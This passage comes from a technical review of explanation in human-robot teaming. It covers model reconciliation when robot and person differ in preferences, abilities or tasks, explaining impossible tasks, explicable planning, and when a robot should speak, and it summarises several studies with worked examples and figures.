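The inference at the start of this section, from different policies to different models, fails when two plans are equally good. Suppose two corridors lead to the pantry, each six moves long. The robot takes the left one and the person would take the right one. They can have the same abilities and the same model and still choose differently, because both plans are optimal and the planning procedure has to pick one. By Sakai and Nagai's definition the robot has something to explain, but there is no difference between the models for it to correct.

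Chakraborti and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing costs instead of policies and requiring only that the robot's plan be optimal in the corrected model. If two corridors are equally long, the robot's plan already costs the same as the best plan in the person's model, so the search stops at once with an empty explanation.

Ties also affect what a robot can infer from a teammate's actions. If a teammate is equally likely to take the right-hand corridor whether or not they know a rule, seeing them take it doesn't change the probability that they know the rule. A robot that compares the teammate's plan with a single plan of its own, as in the cooking study, might wrongly treat the choice as a mistake.

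The person may still be surprised. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an unexpected route can confuse people even if its expected reward is the same. In the paper, drones help a person search a maze for treasure and recommend where to go next. They may explain a recommendation when either its expected reward or its path differs from what the person expects, and differences near the person count more. The path condition covers the two corridors. There, the robot might only need to say "both ways are equally long", although this doesn't correct any statement in the person's model.

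In their main study, 91 people played this game with different kinds of explanation or none. Those told what each path would achieve followed 83% of the recommendations and found 8.9 treasures on average. Those shown the probabilities of finding treasure followed 73% and found 7.4, while those given no reasons followed 71% and found 6.3. People did best with the explanations that gave the least information about why the drones had changed their recommendation, so their compliance may not mean they understood the change.

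### When the person wants something else

People with equal abilities and the same knowledge can also have different preferences. Suppose a robot and a person carry muddy boxes through a house. Crossing the carpet takes four moves and going around it takes six. The robot counts only moves, but the person considers dirtying the carpet as bad as three extra moves.

| | Across the carpet | Around the carpet | Best route |
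|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's costs | 4 | 6 | Across |
| Person's costs | 7 | 6 | Around |
| Person's costs after the correction | 4 | 6 | Across |

Requiring only that the robot's plan be optimal in the corrected model doesn't help here. The search can also correct action costs, but only to match the robot's model, so it would lower the cost of crossing the carpet from seven to four. This counts as a complete explanation, but the person still wants a clean carpet. Sreedharan and colleagues do the same with rewards in their version for Markov decision processes, setting the chosen parts of the person's model to the robot's values.

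If the robot is correcting $M^R_h$, the correction is harmless and even useful, because the person learns that the robot doesn't take dirt into account. But under the equal-ability assumption, $M^R_h$ is replaced by $M^H$, which contains the person's own costs. Correcting those costs amounts to telling the person that they are wrong to care about the carpet. The substitution works for facts, where the robot's model may be more accurate, but not for preferences.

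A robot also has trouble telling the two apart. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together, and reports that a few actions often fit several explanations. In the warehouse example, the teammate may know that fragile boxes need inspection and think it isn't worth the trip. Suppose this has a prior probability of 0.1, and such a person would skip the station as often as someone who has never heard of the rule:

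| | At first | After they skip the station | After the robot states the rule and they skip it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the rule and cares about it | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Didn't know the rule | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Knew the rule but doesn't think it's worth the trip | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

However often the robot saw the person skip the station, the last two rows would stay at a ratio of three to one. Stating the rule does separate them if someone who has just learned it and cares about it then skips the station only 10% of the time. An explanation can therefore also test why the person skips the station. If they keep skipping it after hearing the rule, the robot should suspect a preference and stop repeating the rule.

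Some recent systems mostly avoid the problem by correcting beliefs about where things are, which are easier to check. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), the robot estimates where a person thinks each object is and compares this with its own map. A language model then selects the mistakes that matter for the person's current activity, and the robot mentions only those. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) ignores a false belief unless it stops the person from continuing their task. When someone can't find an apple because they are wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator.

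When the robot's preferences differ from the person's, the robot can try to learn the person's. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) studies a team in which the person and the robot can take the same actions but have separate reward functions, neither of which is the true one. The robot updates its estimate of the person's preferences after each action the person chooses.

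Explanations can also help a robot learn what a person values. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a game by Yuan and colleagues in which robot scouts don't know what their user values. The scouts propose plans with explanations that reveal their current estimate of those values, and revise the estimate when the user responds. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature of the task it is unsure about and asks the person to demonstrate what they want. In the house with the carpet, the robot could say that it doesn't know how much dirt matters, and the person could show it by carrying a box around the carpet.

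## What changes when robot and person differ in abilities or tasks?

Suppose a person and a wheeled robot both carry trays from a kitchen to a dining room two steps below. The person takes the steps and the robot takes the ramp. Each has chosen the best route for their own body, so the person's behaviour is no longer a guide to what the robot should do or what the person expects it to do.

Sakai and Nagai briefly discuss cases where the robot and person differ in abilities or tasks. The robot should then compare its policy with the one the person expects it to follow, not the one the person would follow. Sakai and Nagai state that the formulation stays the same.

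If the steps take three moves and the ramp takes five, the two comparisons come out as follows.

| Model | Best plan in it | Differs from the robot's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's model, $M^R$ | Ramp, 5 moves | |
| Person's own task model, $M^H$ | Steps, 3 moves | Yes |
| $M^R_h$, if the person remembers the wheels | Ramp, 5 moves | No |
| $M^R_h$, if the person has forgotten the wheels | Steps, 3 moves | Yes |

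A robot that used $M^H$ would find something to explain on every trip, and would keep telling people who can see its wheels that it can't go down steps. It could also miss a real surprise. Someone with a bad knee also takes the ramp, but may believe that the robot can manage steps and expect it to take them. Because their own plan matches the robot's, a comparison with $M^H$ would show nothing to explain.

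The better comparison is with the person's model of the robot, but that model is harder to estimate, because watching someone carry trays won't show whether they have thought about the robot's wheels. People also can't use their own bodies as a guide to what the robot will do. Sakai and Nagai point out that people seldom need to ask each other "what are you going to do?", because they share a body type, background knowledge and context, but that this question is often important with robots.

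Whether the formulation stays the same depends on how the robot and the person differ. A wheeled robot causes no difficulty, since "the robot can't use steps" is an ordinary correction $\varepsilon$ to the person's model. The formulation has problems when the robot has no policy that does the task, when the person can't understand $\varepsilon$, or when the person is much worse at planning than the robot.

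### A robot arm that explains what it can't do

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* describes the German Aerospace Center's wheelchair with a robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the gripper with a joystick. When the gripper nears an object, the robot offers actions such as grasping, and the user and robot complete the action together. If the robot doesn't offer the action the user wants, the user can ask why.

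The robot has a database of the kinds of object it knows, a world model of the objects it can currently locate, and an action model. The action model lists the actions the robot can take now and the missing precondition for each blocked action. The researchers distinguish five cases, which they call divergences.

| What the person wrongly believes | Example of a question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows this kind of object | Why can't you grasp the pineapple? | It doesn't know pineapples |
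| The robot sees this object now | Why can't you grasp the purple mug? | It sees no purple mug |
| The robot can do this kind of action | Why can't you cut the apple? | It hasn't learned to cut |
| The robot can do this action now | Why can't you pour into the green mug? | It isn't holding the thermos flask |
| The robot can't do this (a false divergence) | Why can't you grasp the apple? | It can |

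A language model picks out the action and the object from the question, and then searches the robot's models in four steps:

1. Look for the object in the database. If it isn't there, tell the person so.
2. Look for the action among those available now. If it is there, tell the person that the robot can do it.
3. Look for the object in the world model. If it isn't there, tell the person so.
4. Look for the action among the blocked ones. If it is there, name the missing precondition. If not, tell the person that the robot hasn't learned this action.

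The question shows that the person expected the action to be possible. The language model also allows for differences in wording, so "greenish cup" can match an object stored as a green mug.

The last answer in step 4 is only a default, so if the language model fails to match the requested action to a blocked one, the robot will wrongly say it lacks that skill. The answer also gives no reason, so a person told that the robot has "not learned" to use steps can't tell whether it might learn one day or never will because it has wheels.

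If the user objects to an explanation, for instance by saying "But the microwave is open!", the system overwrites the state in the robot's model. If the robot has overlooked an object, a vision-language model looks for it in the camera image and suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If the model can't find the object, or moving doesn't help, the system adds the object to the world model anyway and asks the user to steer the gripper towards it, which gives the robot the object's position. These corrections only work for beliefs about the current scene. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or action often takes an expert.

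The researchers first tried the real robot themselves, and it answered all their questions correctly. They then ran a simulated copy three times on each of 40 episodes. Each episode had an image, a world model and a question.

| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain whether an object is in the world model | 13 | 100% |
| Explain a missing precondition | 11 | 79% |
| The same, with a dictionary of unusual names | 11 | 92% |
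| Suggest how to recover | 16 | 78% |

Most of the failures with preconditions came from names that the language model misinterpreted. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. The researchers tested the dictionary of names on the same episodes that had revealed this problem, so it may help less with names it doesn't include. A vision-language model that was given the images but not the robot's models did considerably worse on every task, as one would expect, because a photograph doesn't show what the robot believes.

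The accuracy figures are averages of judgements by one of the researchers and by the language model that produced the answers. The two agreed closely (Cohen's $\kappa = 0.91$), but neither was independent. No users took part, so it isn't known whether the answers would help the people the arm is meant for.

### Showing an inability, and asking for help

A robot can also use movement to show that it can't do something. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, consider tasks in which the gripper gets stuck, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. Their robot moves the rest of its body as the gripper would have moved, so it raises its elbow while its gripper stays on the cup. If the robot just stopped, people might not be able to tell what it was trying to do.

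The robot finds this movement by optimisation. If $\xi_t$ is the position of all its joints at time $t$, it looks for the sequence

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi}\ c(\xi) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_t \lVert \xi_{t+1} - \xi_t \rVert^2,$$

with the gripper fixed at the point of failure and no collisions. The second term keeps the movement smooth. The cost $c$ is low when the elbow, shoulder and base move far in the direction that the gripper should have gone. Kwon and colleagues also tried copying the change in joint angles from a successful lift, but this made the elbow go down.

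In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements, and the others saw the robot repeat the failed action three times. The correct goal was picked from four options by 95% of those who saw the new movements and 60% of those who saw the repetition. The cause of the failure was harder to recognise than the goal. Its average rank was 1.98 with the new movements and 3.02 with repetition, which is about what random ordering would produce if participants ranked all five causes they had been given. Those who saw the new movements also trusted the robot more and were more willing to help it.

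The movement doesn't show whether the cup is unusually heavy or the robot is weak, and Kwon and colleagues treat both as plausible interpretations. But someone who blames the cup rather than the robot's weakness will expect the robot to lift the next one. The method also can't express failures of grasping or perception.

Words can be more specific, and Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how specific they need to be. In their study, 55 people filled a shelf together with a Baxter robot, which sometimes couldn't pick up, carry or place an object and needed help. It explained its failures at one of three levels:

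- *Low:* the failed action and a short request ("I can't carry the object. Carry it for me").
- *Medium:* the cause as well, such as the object being too heavy for its arm.
- *High:* also the last step that had worked, and a more precise request.

When the robot couldn't pick something up, nearly everyone knew what to do, whatever the level of explanation. When it couldn't carry an object, 82% of participants solved the problem in the first round after a low-level explanation, 55% after a medium-level one and 97% after a high-level one. When it couldn't reach the right place on the shelf, 18% succeeded with a low-level explanation and 61% with a high-level one. Khanna and colleagues think many people understood that the robot had failed but put the object on the upper shelf instead of the lower one the robot had meant.

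The high-level request mentioned "the shelf location that is out of my reach", while the medium-level one only asked the person to place the object. The more precise request, rather than the account of what had worked so far, may therefore explain the difference. People who are about to help a robot need to know what to do next, and correcting their model of the robot doesn't necessarily tell them.

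There were four rounds, and for some participants the explanations became shorter after the first. In the last round, 8 of the 11 people who still got high-level explanations put the object in the right place, compared with 4 of the 11 whose explanations had dropped to the low level and 2 of the 11 who no longer got any. (These figures assume that the labels on the paper's tables for the third and fourth rounds were swapped, because the tables otherwise contradict the text.) Khanna and colleagues conclude that brief explanations work about as well once people have heard detailed ones. The lack of a significant difference is weak support for that, because the groups were so small.

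### When the task is impossible

If the robot can't do the task at all, it has no plan for the person to agree with, and the corrected model must be one where no plan reaches the goal. The formula changes only a little, but the explanation is much harder to check because the person has to rule out every plan instead of comparing two. Computers can produce proofs that a task is impossible, but these are designed for other computers to verify.

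In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) look for a step that every plan needs but the robot can't take. One of their examples is a taxi service that refuses to pick up four friends in one car. Any plan for doing this would at some point put three passengers in the car, but a new regulation allows only two, so the person only needs to be told about that limit.

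The method has three steps, illustrated here with a rover that can't reach its goal:

1. *Find the facts that matter.* The method removes facts from the robot's model, which can make the task easier but never harder. If the task is still impossible without any information about soil samples, the explanation can leave them out. If it becomes possible when the rocks are removed, the person needs to know about the rocks.
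2. *Find the necessary subgoals.* In the version without rocks, where plans exist, the method looks for states that every plan passes through.
3. *Find the first subgoal that fails.* It puts the rocks back and tests the subgoals in order. The explanation is that the rover would have to reach a certain square, and the rocks prevent it.

The same method works when a task is possible but the person's conditions make it impossible, as when they insist on a single taxi.

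Sreedharan and colleagues asked people to choose between explanations in a written dialogue about delivering a package. Of 39 people, 95% preferred an explanation built around the failed subgoal to a list of three failed plans. In another group of about 60, three-quarters wanted the subgoal included, and 44% wanted it with one example of a failed plan. The study didn't test whether anyone understood the problem better.

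*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies the idea to tasks with continuous quantities such as battery charge. It looks for regions that every valid plan must cross. One unreachable region would be far easier to understand than the long lists of routes Sarwar's method can produce.

A request can also fail because its parts conflict. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014) finds the smallest part of a requested behaviour that makes it impossible, and distinguishes unsatisfiable requests from unrealizable ones. "Carry the tray through the door and keep the door closed" is unsatisfiable because no environment would allow it. "Always arrive within a minute" is unrealizable if somebody might block the ramp. In that case the robot needs the person to agree to an assumption more than it needs to correct them. The robot in *Robot-Initiated Specification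 Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) works out which assumptions about its surroundings would let it succeed, and asks the user to approve them. The tray robot could ask, "Can I assume that nobody will stand on the ramp?"

### Unknown goals and rejected goals

The robot's task may also differ from the one the person has in mind. Sakai and Nagai note that household robots often have different tasks from people, which makes explanations more important. If the person doesn't know the goal, the formula still applies, because the goal is part of the model. When the pantry robot leaves the cold can in the refrigerator for later, it can add the statement "a cold can must be left" to the person's model, so that the refrigerator plan no longer reaches the goal. If the person has no idea what the robot is doing, they have no expected policy to compare with the robot's, and the robot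 should probably state its goal first.

Rewards are harder, because different mistakes can lead a person to expect the same behaviour. Suppose the tray robot can take a steep ramp of five moves or a gentle one of nine. It has a 10% chance of spilling the drinks on the steep ramp, and it counts a spill as 50 extra moves. The steep ramp then averages $5 + 0.1 \times 50 = 10$ moves, so the robot takes the gentle one.

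| What the person believes | Cost of the steep ramp | Expected route |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a spill, which counts as 50 moves | 10 | Gentle ramp |
| 4% chance of a spill, which counts as 50 moves | 7 | Steep ramp |
| 10% chance of a spill, which counts as 20 moves | 7 | Steep ramp |

The person in the second row is wrong about the ramp, and the person in the third row is wrong about the robot's priorities. Correcting the relevant number fixes each person's expectation. The robot doesn't have to give the exact number, since the gentle ramp is the better choice whenever a spill counts as more than 40 moves. "I try very hard not to spill" might be enough.

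But the person may fully understand this and still want the robot to take the steep ramp, because they would rather mop up than wait. By the formula, the explanation is complete, because the person now expects the gentle ramp. Repeating the explanation won't settle the disagreement, so the person needs a way to tell the robot to change its priorities.

Goals can also come from somebody else. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) lists five kinds of mismatch between what a person assumes and what the robot can confirm. They concern social norms, conflicts between users, the order of steps, the logic of the instruction, and what the robot can perceive or handle. A mismatch exists when an instruction depends on a condition $\phi$ with

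$$\text{sat}_h(\phi) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{sat}_r(\phi) = 0,$$

which means that $\phi$ holds as far as the person is concerned but not according to the robot. If one person orders tea in the dining room and another has asked the robot to stay out during a meeting, the robot has to explain the second request to the first person. The definition works in only one direction. Someone who underestimates the robot, and so never asks it to carry a tray, doesn't produce a mismatch.

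There is little research on explaining mismatched goals. The researchers at the German Aerospace Center, for example, leave them to future work.

### When the person has no words for the robot's model

All these corrections assume that the robot and the person describe the world with the same facts. Sreedharan and colleagues call a shared vocabulary a prerequisite for model reconciliation. A robot that learned from camera images may represent a state as a long list of numbers, with nothing that corresponds to "ramp" or "spill", in which case it cannot write down $\varepsilon$.

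Their solution is to have people supply the concepts. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program works with either the picture on the screen or the contents of the console's memory. A player would talk about being on a ladder, holding the key or standing next to the skull. For each concept, the system needs examples of states where it is true and where it is false, and uses them to train a classifier. If $\mathbb{C}(s)$ is the set of concepts that the classifiers find in state $s$, the system can describe any action $a$ in these terms. It starts by treating every concept as a precondition, and updates the list for each sampled state where the action works:

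$$\text{pre}(a) \leftarrow \text{pre}(a) \cap \mathbb{C}(s).$$

The action's effects are the concepts that appear or disappear when the character carries it out.

Learning every action this way is expensive, so the system can learn just the part that a question calls for, as it did when someone asked why the character couldn't walk left past the skull. A player might also ask why it doesn't attack the skull. (The researchers added this action to the game.) Attacking works, but it is costly, and the system looks for a lower limit on its cost whenever certain concepts $c_1, \dots, c_k$ hold:

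$$C^{abs}(\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}, a) = \min\{C(s,a) : c_1, \dots, c_k \text{ hold in } s\}.$$

The explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. The character's whole plan costs 20, so the player doesn't need the exact figure.

The system also estimates how likely each explanation is to be correct. This matters because an explanation that uses people's own concepts may sound right to them just by confirming what they already thought. Suppose a concept is true in a share $p$ of all states. If the classifiers make no mistakes, each successful action with the concept present multiplies the odds that it is a precondition by $1/p$. Ten successes therefore raise the odds about a thousandfold for a concept that is true in half of all states, but a hundred successes raise them by only about 10% for one that is true in 99.9% of states. In one test in *Bridging the Gap*, the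 correct precondition was very common and reached a probability of only 0.51, although the system had eliminated all the other candidates.

People seem to like these explanations. When the alternative plan was impossible, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation that included the missing precondition to a shorter one that gave only the failed action. For explanations of cost, 16 of 20 preferred the version that used concepts.

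Collecting the vocabulary takes work, though. Six people supplied 25 concepts for one version of a box-pushing puzzle, seven people supplied 38 for another, and the researchers had to write scripts to produce examples of them. The method also assumes that the robot and the person agree on what counts as one action, which is often untrue of a physical robot, whose smallest actions may be motor commands. A language model can avoid much of this work if the robot's facts have English names, but much then depends on those names, as with the IKEA cabinet.

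### When the person can't follow the robot's reasoning

The last difference is in the planning procedure. Someone who plans much less well than the robot needs inference reconciliation, because their model may already be right. More facts could make things worse by giving them more to consider, so they may need a smaller model instead.

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats a less expert person's model as a copy of the robot's with some facts left out. In one example, a rover on Mars returns to its base before taking a rock sample, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover needs more than 75% charge to take the sample. The operator may not know about any combination of three battery thresholds and the rover's storage, so there are up to 16 models the operator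 could have.

The robot doesn't have to find out which of these models the operator has. It keeps the models in which the operator's suggestion would work, takes the least detailed of them, and looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the suggestion fail there. An explanation that works for a less detailed model also works for the more detailed ones. Here the 75% threshold is enough, so the rover can leave out the other thresholds and its storage. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, so it can take a very long time when there are many facts.

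The operator has fewer facts to think about and only one alternative to check, but still has to trust the rover's conclusion that no other plan is better.

Even a short explanation can be hard to follow if it comes in the wrong order. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amy, who suggests going to an outlet shop. Monica replies that the car is ready, that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday, so they should go to the park. Amy takes the car and the weather as reasons to go shopping until she hears about the holiday. If Monica had mentioned the holiday first, Amy would have taken them as reasons to go to the park. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two orders, because Amy ends up with the same model either way.

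Zakershahrak and colleagues therefore look for the order that takes the least mental effort. If $M_i$ is the person's model after $i$ corrections, they minimise the sum

$$\sum_i \rho(M_i, M_{i+1}),$$

where $\rho$ is the effort of absorbing one correction. They estimate $\rho$ from the orders that people chose when giving explanations. It depended partly on the task and partly on how each correction changed the person's plan, which suggests that people replan while they listen instead of waiting until the end. In an escape-room task, explanations in the learned order led to better performance and a lower mental load than two other methods.

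### Which differences a corrected fact can repair

| Difference | Is a corrected fact enough? | What else may help |
|---|---|---|
| The person misjudges what the robot can do | Usually | A precise request, if the person has to help |
| The task is impossible | Partly | A necessary step that fails, or a question about an assumption |
| The person doesn't know the robot's goal or reward | Yes | |
| The person rejects the robot's goal or reward | No | A way to change the robot's priorities |
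| The person doesn't share the robot's vocabulary | Only after translation | Concepts that the person supplies |
| The person can't reason as far as the robot | Often not | Fewer facts, a better order, or an answer about one alternative |

Sakai and Nagai's claim therefore holds for missing facts about the robot's body, surroundings and goals, as long as both sides can express them. It is more troublesome when the person rejects the robot's goal or reasons less well than the robot, because the robot may not detect that its explanation has failed. If it assumes that the person shares its goal, or uses its own planner to predict what they will conclude, it will count the explanation as complete while the person still objects or is confused.

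## When should the robot explain, and when should it change its behaviour?

Most of the methods so far keep the robot's plan fixed and change what the person believes. A robot can also leave those beliefs alone and do what the person expects. It then has little or nothing to explain, but it may have to take a longer route or do unnecessary work.

Researchers call this explicable planning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, define an explicable plan as one that the robot can carry out and that is close to optimal in the person's model of the robot:

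$$C(\pi, M^R) < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad C(\pi, M^R_h) \approx C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

One of their examples is a Mars rover that can carry all its samples at once after a recent update. A Martian who has been spying on it knows only the old, cautious rover, and expects it to collect and transmit soil and rock data before it takes a picture. Once the updated rover is in position, it needs one action to take the picture, but the Martian expects six. The rover can either carry out the five unnecessary actions or explain up to six differences between the models.

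*Expectation-Aware Planning* uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the plan be optimal among those that work in both models. A person might accept that such a plan is possible and still wonder why the robot didn't choose a better one.

### Expected behaviour for learned policies

Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning. When outcomes are uncertain, one policy can produce many different runs, so they compare how likely each run is. Let $p_R(\tau)$ be the probability of run $\tau$ under the robot's policy, and $p_h(\tau)$ its probability according to the person. The robot looks for the policy that maximises

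$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(p_R \,\|\, p_h).$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical, and grows as the robot takes more actions that the person considers unlikely. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the robot will give up to avoid such actions.

The robot doesn't know $p_h$, which depends on what the person believes about the environment ($T_h$) and on the policy they expect ($\pi_h$). Gong and Zhang show that it doesn't have to learn these separately, because the divergence depends only on

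$$u = \log T_h(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \pi_h(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The robot shows people pairs of short clips, asks which one is more expected, and fits $u$ to their answers. It then trains with the reward $r + \lambda u$ plus a term that rewards varied actions and another that rewards going where outcomes are random, because its choices stand out less there. The last term seems an odd goal for a physical robot.

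In four simulated navigation tasks, programs stood in for the observers. In two of the tasks, the observer wrongly thought that the robot would slip on ice and cope well with sand. Where sand would actually have trapped the robot, it ignored the expectation and crossed the ice. Where it could cross the sand at a higher cost, it did so, and earned an average return of 92.4, compared with 93.3 for a policy that took no account of the observer. An older method, which learns one policy from rewards and another from feedback and multiplies them, got stuck in the first case. (The paper's scores for explicability are mostly positive, which a negative divergence can't be, so they probably include the task reward.)

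Gong and Zhang also tested a simulated car on a highway slippery with sleet, where the car in front suddenly slowed. Of the 14 people whose feedback they used for training, 12 expected the brakes to work well despite the sleet. Another 11 people then rated three policies from 1 to 10.

| What the car learned from | What it did | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward and expectations | Braked, then changed lane | 7.6 |
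| Expectations only | Braked and stayed in lane, dangerously close to the other car | 5.9 |
| Task reward only | Changed lane at once | 5.0 |

The differences were significant overall ($p = 0.037$), but the test assumed that three separate groups had rated the policies, when the same people had rated all three. The ratings also don't show whether people liked the first policy because they expected it or because it looked safe.

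When the robot decides against the expected behaviour, as it did on the ice, the observer will still be surprised. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that a real system would have to explain why it ignored the person's preferences.

### Weighing extra work against explanations

Chakraborti and colleagues have the robot choose its plan and its explanation together. The plan must work in the robot's model and be optimal in the person's corrected model. Among the combinations that meet both conditions, the robot picks the one that minimises

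$$C(\pi, M^R) + \beta\,|\mathcal{E}|,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections and $\beta$ is the extra plan cost the robot would accept to avoid one correction. (The paper puts a weight $\alpha$ on the extra plan cost instead, so $\beta = 1/\alpha$, and a high $\alpha$ means more explaining.)

For the commander study with the search-and-rescue maps, Chakraborti and colleagues report the average cost of three kinds of route and the average number of corrections each needed. The last three columns give the total calculated from these figures for different values of $\beta$.

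| Route | Plan cost | Corrections | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 | **8** | 15.5 | 30.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 | **12.5** | 18.5 |
| Fully expected | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | **16** |

The robot should take its own best route if $\beta$ is below 2, the balanced route if $\beta$ is between 2 and 7.5, and the expected route if $\beta$ is above 7.5. These thresholds are only an illustration, because the averages behind them come from different sets of cases (124, 25 and 40) and some maps had no balanced route or no fully expected route.

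A high $\beta$ makes sense for a rover on Mars or a robot in a collapsed building, where communication is limited. It makes less sense for a robot that repeats the same task many times, because the person only has to hear the corrections once, while the robot would take a longer route on every trip. Over ten trips, the total cost is $55 + 2.5\beta$ for the robot's best route and $85 + \beta$ for the balanced one, so the first threshold rises from 2 to 20. This assumes that the same corrections cover every trip and that the person remembers them.

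There is also a cheaper way to correct someone's model, which is to let them watch. In an example from *Expectation-Aware Planning*, each move costs the robot 10. Its best route takes eight moves and needs two corrections. Another route goes through a door that the commander thinks is locked. That route costs 100, but opening the door shows the commander that it is unlocked, so the robot has to explain only one thing. (This counts a move that is missing from the plan as printed.)

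| Cost of one correction | Best route, two corrections | Door route, one correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **82** | 101 |
| 100 | 280 | **200** |

The robot should switch to the door when a correction costs more than 20. If the designer lets it look suboptimal for a penalty, it takes the door without explaining.

Finding the best combination can take a long time. The original method by Chakraborti and colleagues searches through possible models, as in ordinary model reconciliation. On six test problems, it took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models differed in two statements, and between 53 seconds and an hour and a half when they differed in ten. *Expectation-Aware Planning* uses an ordinary planner with an added check that the plan is optimal in the person's corrected model. This method solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, while an approximate version of the older search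 solved 22.

### How often people asked for an explanation

The objective counts only the robot's costs. One indication of what the person gains is how often participants in the commander study asked for an explanation.

People asked for an explanation about equally often whether the robot took its own best route or a balanced one. This is to be expected, because both kinds of route look suboptimal until the person has heard the corrections. Taking the balanced route made the explanation shorter but did not make people less likely to want one.

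Chakraborti and colleagues found that participants asked for fewer explanations when the robot's route was fully expected, but still asked about a third of the time, even though the robot had nothing to correct. A robot that incurs a penalty of 16 instead of 5.5 to avoid giving an explanation may therefore be asked for one anyway. Confirmation that the route is the best one would help these participants, but the objective doesn't include it.

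Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, though this pattern is tentative because there were only 27 participants. A single weight for everyone would suit neither group well. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the robot should learn the weight for each person.

### Expectations that the robot cannot meet

A robot can do what the person expects only if its body allows it. For the wheeled robot that carries trays, a plan that uses the steps has an infinite cost in $M^R$, so the robot takes the ramp however high $\beta$ is. If the person has forgotten about the wheels, the robot has to remind them or leave them puzzled.

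Even the most expected plan the robot can carry out may need an explanation. In a demonstration by Chakraborti and colleagues, a commander expects a Fetch robot to use a corridor that is now blocked. Fetch can go through a new opening in the wall, which requires three corrections to the commander's model. It can also clear some rubble and follow a more familiar route, but it still has to say that the first corridor is blocked. Earlier methods for explicable planning couldn't produce that correction.

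A robot can therefore hold back to match people's expectations only if it can do more than they think. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a bartending robot that can pour with both hands full, while onlookers expect it to put something down first. The robot can do what they expect by taking a few extra actions. If a robot can do less than people think, it has to explain or show its limits, for example with the movements that Kwon and colleagues designed for a robot that can't lift a cup.

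Holding back also has a drawback, because people never find out what the robot can do and it keeps performing worse than it could because of their mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot that has just learned new manoeuvres could reveal a few at a time and otherwise keep to its old behaviour.

### Deciding when to speak

A robot that has decided to explain must still choose when to do so, because constant explanations are annoying. Wang and colleagues propose a simple rule that doesn't require a full estimate of the person's model. For each action $a$, the robot keeps a set $\mathcal{N}(a)$ of actions that the person would expect next.

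1. Before each new action, the robot checks whether it is in the set for the previous action.
2. If it is, the robot carries on without comment.
3. If it isn't, the robot explains the action and adds it to the set.

If the sets start out empty, the robot explains everything the first time. A designer can avoid this by filling in pairs that usually go together, such as opening a door and moving through it. Each user can have their own sets, since someone who asked the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, but someone else may not.

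A second algorithm determines what the robot says. It collects the conditions that led to the current plan, then finds the next action that will change one of them. For example, when the robot goes to the dishwasher and leaves the cups on the table, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed, and the action is opening it.

Wang and colleagues based both algorithms on their kitchen survey, in which people were more likely to want an explanation the more surprised they were. With surprise rated from 1 to 5, the fitted model is

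$$\text{odds of wanting an explanation} = 0.22 \times 3.30^{\,\text{surprise}}.$$

This gives a probability of 89% for someone who rates their surprise at 3 out of 5, and 42% for someone who is not surprised at all. Surprise is therefore a useful signal, but a robot that relies on it alone would stay silent with many people who want to hear something. People in the survey also rated shorter explanations as more useful. Adding one redundant action to the best kind of explanation lowered its average usefulness rating from 4.38 to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88.

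A robot may need to explain a failure even when its movements already hint at the cause. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup that was out of reach. The robot's movements varied in how much they showed about the cause, and in some versions it shook its head. In every version, participants thought the robot should explain the failure.

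The rule's main weakness is that it records pairs of actions but not the reasons for them. Suppose the pantry robot explains on Monday that the refrigerator is empty. On Tuesday it goes to the pantry again, this time to save the last cold can. The action is already in the set, so the robot says nothing, and the person will probably assume that the refrigerator is still empty. Wang and colleagues have a working prototype in a simulated household but have not yet tested it with users.

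### Spreading corrections over the task

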